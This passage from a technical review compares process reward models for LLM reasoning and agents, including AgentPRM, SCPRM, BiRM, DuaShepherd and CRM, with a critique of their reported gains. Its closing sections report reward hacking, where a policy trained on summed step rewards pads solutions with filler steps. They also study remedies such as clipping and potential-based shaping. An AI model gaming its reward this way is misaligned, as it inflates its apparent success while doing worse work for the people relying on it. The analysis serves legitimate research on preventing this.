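with β = 1 in the experiments. The second term penalises errors that change from one action to the next. If two consecutive labels are 0.50 and 0.60, a model that outputs 0.60 and 0.70 is too high by the same amount both times, and the second term is zero. A model that outputs 0.60 and 0.50 has errors of the same size, but it shows a decline where there was an improvement, and the second term adds 0.04.

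If the model matches every label, both loss terms are zero, so the progress term doesn't change AgentPRM's target, only how heavily training penalizes different errors. During a search, AgentPRM ranks candidates by promise alone. Ranking by progress would put two actions from the same position in the same order, because the same previous score is subtracted from both. AgentPRM is therefore a value model with an extra training term, not a bidirectional reward model in the sense used here.

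Xi and colleagues argue that promise alone discourages exploration. In their example, an agent must log in before it can comment, so it has to move temporarily away from its target page. But an accurate estimate of the chance of success would already be higher for going to the login page than for staying, because the agent cannot succeed without logging in. The example is a good argument against scoring by the number of clicks to the target page, but a weaker one against promise.

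### Labels without rollouts from every action

Xi and colleagues collect 16 complete attempts at each task and build the labels from the final results and the model's own current scores. They use temporal-difference learning, in which a model learns partly from its own later predictions, and generalised advantage estimation, which blends the predictions from all later steps. The rollout method from *Math-Shepherd* would instead restart the agent after every action and run it to the end many times.

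Without discounting, and with the outcome $R$ as the value of the last action, the label for an earlier action in an attempt of $T$ actions works out to a weighted average:

$$\hat Q_t = (1-\lambda)\bigl(M_t + \lambda M_{t+1} + \dots + \lambda^{T-t-1} M_{T-1}\bigr) + \lambda^{T-t} R.$$

Xi and colleagues set λ to 0.95. If a three-action attempt succeeds and the model currently scores the second action 0.40, its label is 0.05 × 0.40 + 0.95 × 1 = 0.97. With λ = 1, every action's label would be the final outcome, as in OVM.

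The outcome counts for less in an action's label the further that action is from the end of the attempt. In an attempt of 20 actions, the outcome makes up 38% of the first label, and the model's own scores make up the rest. In an attempt of six actions, it makes up at least 77% of every label, so labels for short tasks are close to OVM's.

Rollout labels required 1.5 to 2.8 times as many generated tokens, depending on the task, and led to lower accuracy in every comparison. However, the rollout baseline used hard labels, which hide large differences in the chance of success. Soft labels from the same 16 rollouts per action would have required no extra tokens and made a stronger baseline.

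### How well AgentPRM works

Xi and colleagues tested AgentPRM in three simulated environments. In WebShop, the agent must find and buy a product that fits a description. In BabyAI, it follows instructions in a grid world with doors, keys and boxes. In TextCraft, it makes items using Minecraft recipes. They compared AgentPRM with an outcome reward model (ORM) and a value model trained on copied outcomes. These results are from the largest beam search, which kept eight partial attempts and tried eight actions from each. They are success rates, except for BabyAI, where they are average rewards out of 100.

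| Task | Base model | ORM | Value model | AgentPRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 8.0 | 57.5 | 62.5 |
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-3B | 57.0 | 54.5 | 76.0 |
| BabyAI | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 78.8 | 88.1 | 90.4 |
| BabyAI | Qwen2.5-3B | 83.7 | 89.1 | 89.8 |
| TextCraft | Qwen2.5-0.5B | 27.8 | 26.8 | 32.9 |
| TextCraft | Qwen2.5-3B | 43.3 | 44.3 | 56.7 |

Across all search sizes, AgentPRM came first in 17 of 18 settings. Its gains ranged from large to negligible, and the test sets have only 90 to 100 tasks each. On TextCraft with the 3B model, AgentPRM solved 12 more of the 97 tasks than the value model did. With the 0.5B model on TextCraft, AgentPRM's best result was 32.9%, the same score that a policy fine-tuned on its own successful attempts reached without search.

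The largest gap, AgentPRM's 21.5-point lead over the value model on WebShop with the 3B model, is hard to explain. The rollout-trained model reached 70.5% in the same search, so AgentPRM's labels account for at most 5.5 points of that lead. The progress term may account for much of the rest if the rollout-trained model also used it, but Xi and colleagues do not say whether it did. They do report that removing the term from AgentPRM lowered its results with both Best-of-N and beam search.

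On grade-school mathematics, the 3B version reached 73.4% in the largest search, compared with 72.9% for the ORM and 71.2% for the value model. Several of AgentPRM's developers also worked on BiRM, but they did not compare the two.

The headline claim is that AgentPRM is more than eight times as compute-efficient as the baselines, which seems to mean that in Best-of-N it matches their accuracy with about an eighth of the attempts. The baselines' accuracy levels off or falls with more attempts. This inflates the ratio, because attempts that bring no improvement still count as compute, so the accuracy gains are a better guide to AgentPRM's value.

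Xi and colleagues also used AgentPRM for reinforcement learning in BabyAI and TextCraft, and report steadier and larger improvement than with the baselines. The only reward in these runs was AgentPRM's score for the last action, so they tested it as an outcome reward model (ORM). The results do not show how well promise or progress works as a reward for each action.

Li and colleagues report less favourable results for AgentPRM, which they adapted to three tool-use benchmarks and tested with two base models on each. In five of the six combinations, it completed fewer tasks than ReAct, which only prompts a model to alternate between reasoning and acting. In the worst case, AgentPRM completed 12.0% of tasks, compared with 34.2% for ReAct. AgentPRM was a competitor to their own method, so they may not have tuned it as carefully as its developers would, but the results suggest that its gains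 may not transfer easily.

Their own model also predicts the chance of success, but its extra loss concerns the gap between two alternative actions from the same position, whereas AgentPRM's concerns consecutive actions. Comparing alternatives matches the choice an agent has to make. Removing the extra loss lowered average task success from 49.7% to 41.9%.

*Process Reward Models for LLM Agents* (Choudhury, 2025) describes an earlier, unrelated system also called AgentPRM. It estimates only the chance of success, using labels averaged from repeated attempts. In ALFWorld, a text game about household tasks, three rounds of training raised a 3-billion-parameter agent's success rate from 64.9% to 88.1%. Choosing the best of 16 proposed actions at each turn raised it to 91.0%. Choudhury considers beam search impractical for agents whose environment responds unpredictably. Beam search also needs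 a separate copy of the environment for each partial attempt, which is possible with a simulated shop but not with a real email account.

### How SCPRM scores a path through a knowledge graph

In *SCPRM*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) score steps in a knowledge graph, which stores facts as links between named things. To find the microRNAs (small molecules that regulate genes) associated with breast cancer, a system might follow a link from the disease to a gene and another from the gene to a microRNA. It might also reach the right microRNA through an irrelevant symptom, but that would be a poor basis for a medical answer.

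SCPRM is designed to prevent what its developers call risk compensation, where later good steps offset an earlier bad one. If the first two steps of a path have safety scores of 0.95 and 0.05, their average is 0.50, but three more steps at 0.95 raise it to 0.77. The path then ranks above one whose five steps all score 0.75, despite containing a step that is almost certainly wrong. Multiplying the scores instead gives 0.04 for the first path and 0.24 for the second. Chen, Liu and colleagues say that ordinary process reward models (PRMs) usually add or average their scores. That is too broad, since Lightman and colleagues multiply them and *Math-Shepherd* takes the lowest, and neither rule lets later steps offset a bad one.

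SCPRM's past score uses multiplication in logarithmic form. If $p_t$ is the estimated risk that step $t$ is unsafe, the past score after $k$ steps is

$$G_k = \sum_{t=1}^{k} \log(1-p_t).$$

This has the same form as the score in Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM). A step with a risk of 0.95 lowers the total by 3.0, and no later step can raise it.

The future score measures how well the path fits the pattern that the question calls for. In the example, the pattern is "disease, gene, microRNA". A language model extracts it from the question, and people review the result. A separate, fixed network turns the question's pattern and the path's pattern into lists of numbers, $u_q$ and $u_k$, and the label is

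$$\exp\bigl(-\lVert u_q - u_k \rVert^2\bigr).$$

The label is 1 for a perfect match and falls towards 0 as the patterns diverge. For example, a squared distance of 0.5 gives 0.61, and a squared distance of 2 gives 0.14. SCPRM learns to predict this label from the question and the path, and its prediction is $w_k$. The total score is $G_k + \log w_k$, which is the logarithm of the product of $w_k$ and all the safety probabilities.

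The future score needs no rollouts, but it doesn't estimate the chance of success. A path from the disease to a gene fits the pattern so far even if the graph contains no link from that gene to a microRNA. Like the opening 4 + 4 = 8 in the Game of 24, such a step can be valid even though the goal can't be reached from it.

Chen, Liu and colleagues train SCPRM on pairs of good and flawed paths, using a loss that rewards scoring the good path higher by a margin, both at the first bad step and at the end. This teaches SCPRM to rank paths, but does not ensure that a step with a "safety probability" of 0.9 is safe 90% of the time.

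### Does the future score remove the bias against long paths?

Multiplying probabilities penalises longer reasoning, as the earlier BiRM example showed. Chen, Liu and colleagues criticise CRM for this because some questions can only be answered by following several links.

This is a bias only if the step scores are too low, as when a model gives 0.95 to steps that are certainly right. If each step really has a 5% chance of being wrong, a longer path is more likely to contain a mistake and should score lower.

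SCPRM can offset the penalty on longer paths, but it does not remove it. Suppose every step scores 0.95. A two-step path that stops short of what the question asks for has $w = 0.60$, while a complete four-step path has $w = 0.95$. The totals, as probabilities, are 0.95² × 0.60 = 0.54 and 0.95⁴ × 0.95 = 0.77, so the longer path scores higher. If both paths are complete and have $w = 0.95$, the totals are 0.86 for the shorter path and 0.77 for the longer one, so the shorter path scores higher even though its individual steps do not.

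The geometric mean, which takes the $k$th root of the product of $k$ scores, removes the length penalty but brings back risk compensation. A path with nineteen steps at 0.95 and one at 0.05 has a geometric mean of 0.82, higher than a path whose steps all score 0.75. Taking the lowest score avoids both problems but ignores every other step.

Zheng (2026), in *StrictPRMBench*, compared the product and the geometric mean of step scores in mathematics by deleting one step from a solution, rescoring it and checking whether the reward model's selection among 32 solutions changed. Averaged over seven reward models and two problem sets, the selection changed 9.6 percentage points more often with the product. The choice had no clear effect on accuracy, though. On unedited solutions to the 500 problems in MATH-500, one reward model picked 372 right answers with the product and 369 with the geometric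 mean. *CoLD* (2025) describes a bias in the other direction, with PRMs giving higher scores to wordier steps. A solution with many short steps could score lower because of both biases.

### How large are SCPRM's gains?

Chen, Liu and colleagues combined SCPRM with Monte Carlo tree search, which repeatedly extends paths that either score well or have had few visits. They tested it on medical questions, questions about Chinese criminal law, and Complex WebQuestions (CWQ), a set of general-knowledge questions. They counted a medical or legal question as a success if a right answer ranked in the top three, and a CWQ question only if a right answer ranked first.

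| Method | Medical | Legal | CWQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better of two prompting methods with GPT-4o-mini | 83.06% | 81.26% | 72.78% |
| SCPRM with Llama3.1-8B | 85.02% | 82.32% | 73.29% |
| SCPRM without the past score | 72.87% | 72.56% | 61.87% |
| SCPRM without the future score | 78.25% | 69.72% | 62.46% |

The gains over the prompting methods are small, at 1.96, 1.06 and 0.51 percentage points, which average to the 1.18 points in the paper's abstract. The standard deviations of SCPRM's results are 1.89, 2.24 and 3.27 points, so only the medical gain exceeds one standard deviation, and only slightly. SCPRM deserves credit for matching these methods with an open 8-billion-parameter model. But the comparison changes the language model, the training and the search together, so it provides little evidence about the value of combining two scores.

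The losses from removing either score look far more impressive, at 7 to 13 points. They probably overstate what each score contributes. Without the future score, SCPRM's remaining score has the same form as CRM's, yet it ranked good paths above flawed ones less often than CRM did with the same base model:

| Model | Medical | Legal | CWQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 91.83% | 86.70% | 80.24% |
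| CRM | 91.54% | 87.03% | 79.56% |
| SCPRM without the future score | 89.73% | 80.34% | 71.26% |
| SCPRM | 95.34% | 88.11% | 81.87% |

A model designed to use one score therefore did better than SCPRM with one score removed. SCPRM's lead over the best single-score model is the fairer measure of the benefit of using both scores. That lead is 3.5 points in medicine, 1.1 in law and 1.6 on CWQ.

These results also give little support to the idea that risk compensation is the main weakness of ordinary PRMs. CRM prevents risk compensation by multiplying, but the ordinary PRM ranked paths more accurately in eight of nine comparisons across three base models and three datasets. CRM's length penalty could explain some of this, but Chen, Liu and colleagues do not report results by path length.

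### What counts as the past and the distance to the goal

BiRM, AgentPRM and SCPRM have less in common than their descriptions suggest:

| System | Score for the past | Score for the distance to the goal |
|---|---|---|
| BiRM | Whether a language model would judge the steps correct | The policy's chance of reaching the right answer |
| AgentPRM | None when choosing actions; in training, the change since the previous action | The expected final reward |
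| SCPRM | The estimated safety of every step so far | How closely the path fits the question's pattern |

AgentPRM does not penalise a mistake that the agent can recover from, which is appropriate for a wrong click. But if an agent deletes a customer's files and then completes its task, AgentPRM would not give the deletion a low score unless the final reward takes account of it. SCPRM would penalise the deletion permanently, but it would do the same to a wrong click that the agent had undone with the back button. The labelling rule in *AgentProcessBench* lies between the two. A mistake gets −1, and so does every later action that depends on it, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to an unrelated part of the task.

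Some newer systems for agents score errors and progress separately. *BlueLM-GUI Technical Report* (2026), on agents that operate phones, measures progress as the share of necessary sub-goals reached and also has a language model rate each action +1, 0 or −1. *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents* (2026) scores both how well the agent carried out an action and what the action contributed. *ViStep-RL* (2026), on agents that work with images, rewards the change in verified progress and subtracts a fixed penalty for each error, such as a failed tool check or an unsupported answer. An agent that loses a verified result and then recovers it makes no net progress but is still penalized for every error.

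## Do the combined scores select better solutions?

In their developers' own tests, bidirectional reward models usually select correct answers a few percentage points more often than models with a single score. It is less clear whether the gain comes from combining the correctness of past steps with the chance of success, or simply from having two scores.

### BiRM's results

Chen and colleagues tested BiRM with all three base models on GSM8K, MATH-500 and Gaokao2023. They used Best-of-N with up to 512 solutions per problem and beam search with up to 100 candidates. They compared it with an outcome reward model (ORM), a process reward model (PRM), and two methods that learn from rollouts, *Math-Shepherd* and ER-PRM.

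In Best-of-N, BiRM with Qwen2.5-7B picked a correct answer 68.3% of the time on average, compared with 66.3% for the PRM. With Llama3.1-8B, the averages were 54.1% for BiRM and 51.5% for the PRM. BiRM did not have the highest accuracy in every individual comparison.

The paper's abstract highlights larger gains from beam search on MATH-500. Using Llama3.1-8B with 100 candidates, BiRM beat the PRM by 3.8 percentage points (19 of the 500 problems) and the ORM by 5.0. With Qwen2.5-7B, the leads were 1.8 points (nine problems) and 2.4 points.

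An ORM scores finished solutions, so using one to guide a beam search may seem odd. In the appendix, Chen and colleagues label the ORM column "OVM", the value model that learns from copied outcomes. If that label is accurate, BiRM beat both a correctness score alone and a success estimate alone. The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of adding the two scores, because BiRM's success estimate learned from eight rollouts per step and OVM's from one outcome per solution.

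### How firm are these leads?

The biggest worry is that Chen and colleagues may have chosen the weight β for each test set by its accuracy on the test problems. With β = 0, BiRM would rank solutions by its correctness score alone. Trying several values, including zero, and keeping the one with the best test accuracy could therefore never do worse than the correctness score, even if the success estimate were random. The published values are all at least 1, which suggests that the success estimate helps, but the size of the benefit is uncertain.

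For beam search, the main results give each method's accuracy at its own best beam size (the number of prefixes that survive each round). If three beam sizes are equally good and each measured accuracy has a random error of about one point, the best of the three will look about 0.85 points better than it is. This inflates every method's reported accuracy, so much of the effect cancels out in a comparison, but someone using BiRM has to choose a beam size before seeing the answers.

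Some of the gaps are also close to the spread between runs with different random seeds. Even without that spread, 500 problems are too few to measure small differences reliably. If two reward models get different results on 75 of the problems, and each is equally likely to be right on those, the standard error of the difference is √75 ≈ 8.7 problems, or 1.7 points. BiRM's lead of 1.8 points over the PRM would then be about one standard error, and its lead of 3.8 points a little over two. Averaging over seeds reduces the noise from sampling solutions, but not the noise from having only these 500 problems.

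BiRM is still probably no worse than its competitors, since it leads in most comparisons across base models and test sets, which would rarely happen by chance alone. But a gain of about two points seems more reasonable to expect than four or five.

### Is it just the benefit of averaging?

In Best-of-N, BiRM's success estimate acts like an ORM's score, so BiRM in effect combines two scores for the same finished solution. Combining two scores usually works better than using one, as long as they aren't wrong in all the same cases.

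Averaging two graders' scores can improve the ranking of solutions even if both graders measure the same thing. Suppose a right solution deserves a score 0.2 higher than a wrong one, and each grader's scores have random errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. A single grader ranks the two solutions correctly 76% of the time. The average of two graders ranks them correctly 84% of the time if their errors are independent, and 79% of the time if their errors have a correlation of 0.5.

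In one experiment, Chen and colleagues combined an existing ORM and PRM from RLHFlow, an open-source project, instead of training a new model with two heads. The pair scored 57.8%, compared with 56.6% for the better model alone and 51.4% for the other. So the method can help even without joint training, though only by 1.2 points here.

But the "PRM" in this pair probably doesn't judge correctness well. According to Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, who compared methods of labelling steps, RLHFlow's PRMs follow *Math-Shepherd* and learn from rollouts. Both models in the pair therefore learned from final answers. When Zhang, Zheng and colleagues tested RLHFlow's two PRMs on solutions with a right answer but a faulty step, the models found the error only 11.4% and 9.7% of the time. It is hard to credit the pair's gain to such a weak correctness signal.

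To test whether BiRM's advantage comes from the difference between its two kinds of label, one could train two PRMs with different random seeds and add their scores, do the same with two value models, and check whether BiRM still does better. Chen and colleagues report no such test. Zhang, Gao and colleagues ran a similar one for BiPRM and found that a second ordinary model was sometimes almost as useful as reading the solution in reverse.

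### DuaShepherd's results, head by head

Wu and colleagues come closer to separating the causes because they report results for each of DuaShepherd's heads alone, for the product of their scores, and for the two single-score models that supplied its training labels. The table gives the percentage of MATH-500 problems on which each method picked a correct answer from 64 solutions, for three 7-billion-parameter policies.

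| Method | Mistral | DeepSeekMath | Qwen2.5-Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| One solution, no selection | 26.6 | 41.2 | 54.0 |
| Most common answer | 36.2 | 55.6 | 84.0 |
| Separate correctness model | 47.2 | 59.4 | 80.8 |
| Separate potential model | 47.2 | 54.4 | 82.0 |
| Product of the separate models | 49.8 | 60.2 | 82.4 |
| DuaShepherd, correctness head only | 50.6 | 62.6 | 80.4 |
| DuaShepherd, potential head only | 50.4 | 56.0 | 82.4 |
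| DuaShepherd, product of both heads | 52.6 | 62.2 | 82.4 |
| At least one right answer among the 64 | 75.0 | 86.2 | 89.0 |

DuaShepherd beats both separate models with every policy, as Wu and colleagues claim. But compared with using its better head alone, multiplying its two heads' scores gains 2.0 points with Mistral, loses 0.4 with DeepSeekMath and ties with Qwen2.5-Math. Multiplying the separate models' scores helps a little more reliably, with gains of 2.6, 0.8 and 0.4 points over the better of the two models.

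Much of DuaShepherd's advantage therefore comes from better heads. With Mistral, each head alone beats the separate model that labelled its data by more than three points, which is more than multiplying their scores adds. Wu and colleagues credit this to training the heads together. That may be right, but the correctness head was also trained on solutions from the *Math-Shepherd* dataset, while the model that labelled them was trained on solutions from PRM800K. Training a one-headed model on the same new correctness labels would show how much the second head contributes, but the paper doesn't include this comparison.

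The reward model's size matters at least as much. When Wu and colleagues trained a 72-billion-parameter version on DuaShepherd's data, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 52.6% to 56.2%.

### CRM's gains come from pruning

Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM) provides a different kind of test because all its labels come from rollouts and final answers. Zhang, Shan and colleagues compared it with other reward models, including an ORM, an ordinary PRM and PQM, which learns to rank the steps within a solution. They trained all of them on the same data with the same base models. CRM has no separate source of information about correctness, so any advantage must come from how it links the steps.

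CRM has only a small advantage in Best-of-N. It came first in 11 of 20 settings on MATH-500 and GSM-Plus. When choosing among 128 solutions to each MATH-500 problem, the version based on Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct picked a correct one for 56.6% of the problems, compared with 55.8% for PQM and 54.6% for the PRM. At least one of the 128 solutions was correct for 90.2% of the problems, so all three models missed most of the gain that a perfect selector could have achieved.

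After training on reasoning from a wide range of subjects, CRM also led in 13 of 15 settings in biology, business, health, history and physics. It beat the better competitor by less than five points each time.

CRM's lead is clearer with beam search. It had the highest accuracy in 21 of 24 settings, again with each method at its best beam size. The three exceptions all involve Llama3.1-8B. With 100 candidates on MATH-500, the CRM version based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 64.1%, against 61.1% for PQM and 60.1% for the PRM.

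The full results also allow an unplanned comparison. In some runs, the search kept every candidate at every round, so the reward model affected only the choice among the finished solutions. These runs are equivalent to Best-of-N. In other runs, the search kept only a quarter of the candidates each round. The table averages the MATH-500 results for the two Qwen-based versions with 4, 8 and 20 candidates.

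| Reward model | Search keeps every candidate | Search keeps a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PRM | 53.3% | 53.7% |
| PQM | 54.4% | 55.7% |
| CRM | 54.1% | 58.4% |

CRM is no better than PQM at scoring finished solutions. It outperforms PQM only when the search discards weak prefixes, which requires useful scores for unfinished solutions. This advantage is surprising given the definition of $S(t)$, which leaves out the risk of losing the answer later. The pattern doesn't hold for Llama3.1-8B, where stricter pruning lowered CRM's average from 39.8% to 39.2%.

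Pruning with a correctness score can do little better than choosing among finished solutions, even when the reward model is large. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues used their 72-billion-parameter PRM to pick the best of eight candidate steps at each point in a solution. Average accuracy over seven test sets was 66.6%, compared with 66.5% when an ORM of the same size chose among eight finished solutions. They point out that the step with the highest correctness score may not lead to the right answer, and suggest combining such scores with a value model's estimates. BiRM's beam search tests that idea, so it is more informative than BiRM's Best-of-N results.

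### Best-of-N can reward a lenient judge

All the selection results so far are based on the number of correct final answers. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues argue that this measure can favour reward models that tolerate bad reasoning.

In the earlier 16/64 example, the policy might write two solutions. One strikes out the sixes and gets 1/4. The other correctly simplifies the fraction to 4/16, then slips and writes 1/5. A strict correctness model scores the first solution 0.05 because its method is invalid, but scores the second 0.30 because it detects the slip with less confidence. It therefore selects the second solution, which Best-of-N counts as a failure because the answer is wrong. A more lenient model that scores striking out the sixes as valid selects 1/4, which counts as a success.

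Zhang, Zheng and colleagues checked how often this happens by having people review solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct that reached the right answer. A substantial share contained faulty steps, and the share was larger for harder problems. Of the public PRMs they tested, only their own two found the faulty step in such solutions more than half the time on average.

They also looked at which step gets the lowest score, since that step largely decides a solution's rank when a PRM multiplies its scores or takes the minimum. For four public PRMs, the lowest score fell on the final step, which usually contains the answer, in more than 40% of solutions, so these models behaved much like ORMs. Developers who improve a PRM by watching its Best-of-N accuracy may make it more like an ORM without noticing.

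Best-of-N therefore favours the half of BiRM that estimates the chance of reaching the goal. Adding this estimate, which is in effect an ORM's score, to a correctness score should raise the number of right answers. But some of the extra ones may come from lucky solutions that the PRM rejected for good reason, so the count cannot show whether BiRM also selects sounder reasoning.

Wu and colleagues also ran DuaShepherd on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first faulty step. The product of the two heads' scores reached an average F1 of 65.5, compared with 59.0 for the correctness head and 27.2 for the potential head. Combining the scores improved error detection by 6.5 points over the correctness head, a much larger gain than any in the selection tests.

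Part of this gain may simply come from marking more steps as wrong. Wu and colleagues marked a step as wrong when its score fell below 0.5, whichever score they used. The product can never be higher than the correctness score, so it flags every step that the correctness head flags, and some others. If the correctness head is too lenient at 0.5, multiplying its score by almost any number below 1 would help. Raising the head's threshold might have had a similar effect, but Wu and colleagues do not report trying it. The gain was largest on the easy GSM8K problems, where the potential head was about as good as the correctness head, which suggests that the potential scores did add information there. On Omni-MATH, where the potential head's F1 was only 4.9, the product still gained 2.2 points, and a stricter threshold seems the likelier reason.

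### Stronger policies

The case for combined scores weakens as the policy improves. With Qwen2.5-Math, the strongest of the three policies Wu and colleagues tested, DuaShepherd was right 82.4% of the time. Taking the most common of the 64 answers, which needs no reward model, was right 84.0% of the time.

Wu and colleagues blame outdated training data. Their reward models were trained on solutions by older policies, while Qwen2.5-Math's solutions contain Chinese text and garbled characters that were absent from that data. They expect training on solutions closer to the policy's own to help. There is also less room for improvement, since choosing the most common answer already scores within five points of the 89.0% that a perfect selector would reach.

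Other reward models have the same problem. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues had reward models choose among eight solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct. Their own 7-billion-parameter PRM, the best of its size, averaged 69.9%, just below the 70.2% from choosing the most common answer. Their 72-billion-parameter PRM reached 70.7%. A reward model much smaller than the policy may improve little on choosing the most common answer.

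These are all small or old systems by the standards of late 2026. BiRM's policies had 3 to 8 billion parameters, and leading systems have since largely solved GSM8K and MATH-500. A two-point gain for a policy that fails a third of MATH-500 problems is weak evidence of how much combined scores would help a policy that almost never fails them. Harder problems would be a better test, and rollout labels were also least accurate on them.

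More recent work has also changed the model that judges the solutions. *AgentV-RL* (2026) trains language models to reason about a solution before giving a verdict. When choosing among 128 solutions to each problem, its verifier based on Qwen3-4B picked a correct one for 79.0% of MATH-500 problems and 57.4% of Gaokao2023 problems. An untrained reasoning model of the same family and size did so for 72.4% and 51.9%. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a much harder competition, the trained verifier picked correctly on 16 and the untrained one on 11. These accuracies aren't comparable with BiRM's, because they depend on which model generated the candidate solutions. But this training improved accuracy more than adding a second score did in most of the tests above.

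The closest 2026 relative of the bidirectional models is Reasoning State Propagation (RSP), which Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, train on both human step labels and final-answer labels. RSP has a single score, $p_t$, the probability that the reasoning contains no unresolved error after step $t$. For each step, the model predicts a probability $b_t$ that the step breaks sound reasoning and a probability $r_t$ that it repairs faulty reasoning. The score is then

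$$p_t = p_{t-1}(1-b_t) + (1-p_{t-1})\,r_t.$$

In the algebra problem, suppose the slip at step 3 has lowered the score to 0.05, and the policy corrects it at step 4. If $b_4 = 0.02$ and $r_4 = 0.90$, the new score is 0.05 × 0.98 + 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.90. CRM's score could never recover like this. The step labels train $p_t$ at the steps people have checked. The final-answer labels train it at the last step, and the signal passes back through the formula to earlier steps.

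Gan and colleagues tested selection with six policies from the Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek families. They report that RSP beats the usual PRMs in search and selection, and that in beam search it improves on the PRM that Zhang, Zheng and colleagues released by an average of 5.6%. RSP's newer base model, Qwen3-4B, could account for some of the improvement.

Their baselines are more useful than the headline figure. One is an ordinary PRM that also learns from final-answer labels at the last step, and another is CRM with an additional loss for the same labels. These help separate the effect of having two kinds of label from the effect of how a model combines them, which BiRM's tests don't do. But none of the baselines has separate heads for correctness and success, so the experiment doesn't show how BiRM or DuaShepherd would have done with the same data and policies.

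## Why do step rewards invite reward hacking in training?

Best-of-N and beam search only compare step scores, but reinforcement learning usually adds them up and trains the policy to maximize the total. The policy can therefore increase its reward by writing more steps as well as better ones. If each plausible step gets 0.9, a 5-step solution gets 4.5, and the same solution padded to 25 steps gets 22.5.

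When step scores are added together, a model can easily raise its total reward by writing filler. A sentence like "Let us look at the equation again" contains no mistake and leaves the right answer as reachable as before, so even a perfectly accurate reward model would give it high scores for both correctness and chance of success. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes the same problem in reinforcement learning generally, where a bonus for every step can favour longer attempts or a delayed ending.

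BiRM's combined score $f$ would also reward padding if trainers summed it over the steps, because neither of its terms is ever negative. After step 2 of the algebra problem, the product of the correctness scores is 0.97 and the success estimate is 0.93. With β = 3, $f$ is 0.97 + 2.79 = 3.76, and every filler step that leaves both scores unchanged adds another 3.76 to the total. This doesn't matter in Best-of-N, because each candidate gets only one value of $f$. DuaShepherd's product is never negative either, so summing it would have the same effect.

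### Padding in practice

Gao, Xu and colleagues documented the problem in October 2024 in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on mathematics problems, combining a verifiable reward for a right answer with a reward model's score for every step. The reward model learned from hard rollout labels, as in *Math-Shepherd*, so its scores were closer to estimates of the chance of success than to ratings of each step's correctness. The policy solved 24.9% of the MATH test problems before training and only 11.2% after the first pass through the data. With the verifiable reward alone, it reached 30.6%.

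In one example, the trained policy was asked for the tenth term of a sequence. It wrote steps such as "Understand pattern", "Establish formula" and "Solve" without doing any of these things, and earned 0.93 to 0.98 for each. Later steps shrank to a single word or an emoji and scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but any positive score adds to the total, which reached 146.42. In the training settings that Gao and colleagues list, a right answer earned 5, less than the 5.4 from six filler steps at 0.9 each.

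They tried two remedies. The first, clipping, subtracts a threshold η from each score and then caps the result at zero:

$$r_k^{\text{clip}} = \min(r_k - \eta,\ 0).$$

With η = 0.8, a step that scores 0.95 gets a reward of 0, and a step that scores 0.30 gets −0.50. Adding filler steps can therefore no longer increase the total reward, and adding weak ones reduces it.

The second remedy, called Delta, subtracts the next step's score from each step's own score and gives the last step no process reward. Suppose the steps before the last one score 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95. Their rewards are then 0.10, −0.15 and 0.95. Reinforcement learning credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that point on, which is 0.90 for the first step, 0.80 for the second and 0.95 for the third. Each step is therefore credited with only its own score, however many steps follow.

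Delta stops step rewards from accumulating, but it does not reward progress. A filler step that scores 0.95 still gets 0.35 more credit than a difficult, useful step that scores 0.60. If a correct answer earns a reward of 5, the extra 0.35 outweighs a drop of up to seven percentage points in the chance of success. Clipping the scores before applying Delta reduces this advantage, because all steps above the threshold then get the same credit.

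| Rewards used in training | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% |
| Verifiable reward only | 30.6% |
| Plus raw step scores | 11.2% |
| Plus clipped scores | 30.3% |
| Plus Delta | 30.7% |
| Plus clipping and Delta | 31.4% |

The remedies clearly prevented the collapse, but the benefit of the repaired step rewards is less clear. Across six policies of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, adding them to the verifiable reward raised accuracy by an average of only 0.4 points when the policy wrote its most probable solution, and by 1.2 points when it sampled solutions at random.

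Padding has since appeared in other tasks. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), a model that earned process rewards for writing critiques learned to repeat the same critiques. Its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell.

### Rewarding the change in the success estimate

A more direct way to stop padding is to reward each step for how much it changes the success estimate. Let $V_t$ be the estimate after step $t$, and $V_0$ the estimate from the question alone. If step $t$ earns $V_t - V_{t-1}$, every intermediate estimate appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and they all cancel:

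$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}(V_t - V_{t-1}) = V_T - V_0.$$

This is a telescoping sum. A filler step that leaves the estimate at 0.93 gets a reward of 0.93 − 0.93 = 0. A detour that lowers the estimate and then restores it also gets a total reward of 0.

The earlier success estimates for the algebra problem show the difference, assuming $V_0$ = 0.85:

| Solution | Sum of the estimates | Sum of the changes |
|---|---|---|
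| Correct, four steps | 3.80 | 0.14 |
| Slip at step 3, four steps | 1.96 | −0.84 |
| Slip at step 3, with ten filler steps after step 2 | 11.26 | −0.84 |

Summing the estimates gives the padded wrong solution a total almost three times that of the correct one. Summing the changes instead gives both wrong solutions the same low total.

### Potential-based reward shaping

Rewarding changes is an instance of a much older method. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away, so it learned to ride in circles around the starting point. Klassen uses this case in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) to explain the solution that Ng, Harada and Russell found in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999).

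Their method assigns a number called a potential, $\Phi(s)$, to every state $s$. For a language model, the state is the prefix. When the policy moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it earns the ordinary reward plus

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less when it is below 1. With γ = 1 and distance to the goal as the basis of the potential, riding away costs the cyclist exactly what riding towards the goal earned, so a full circle earns nothing.

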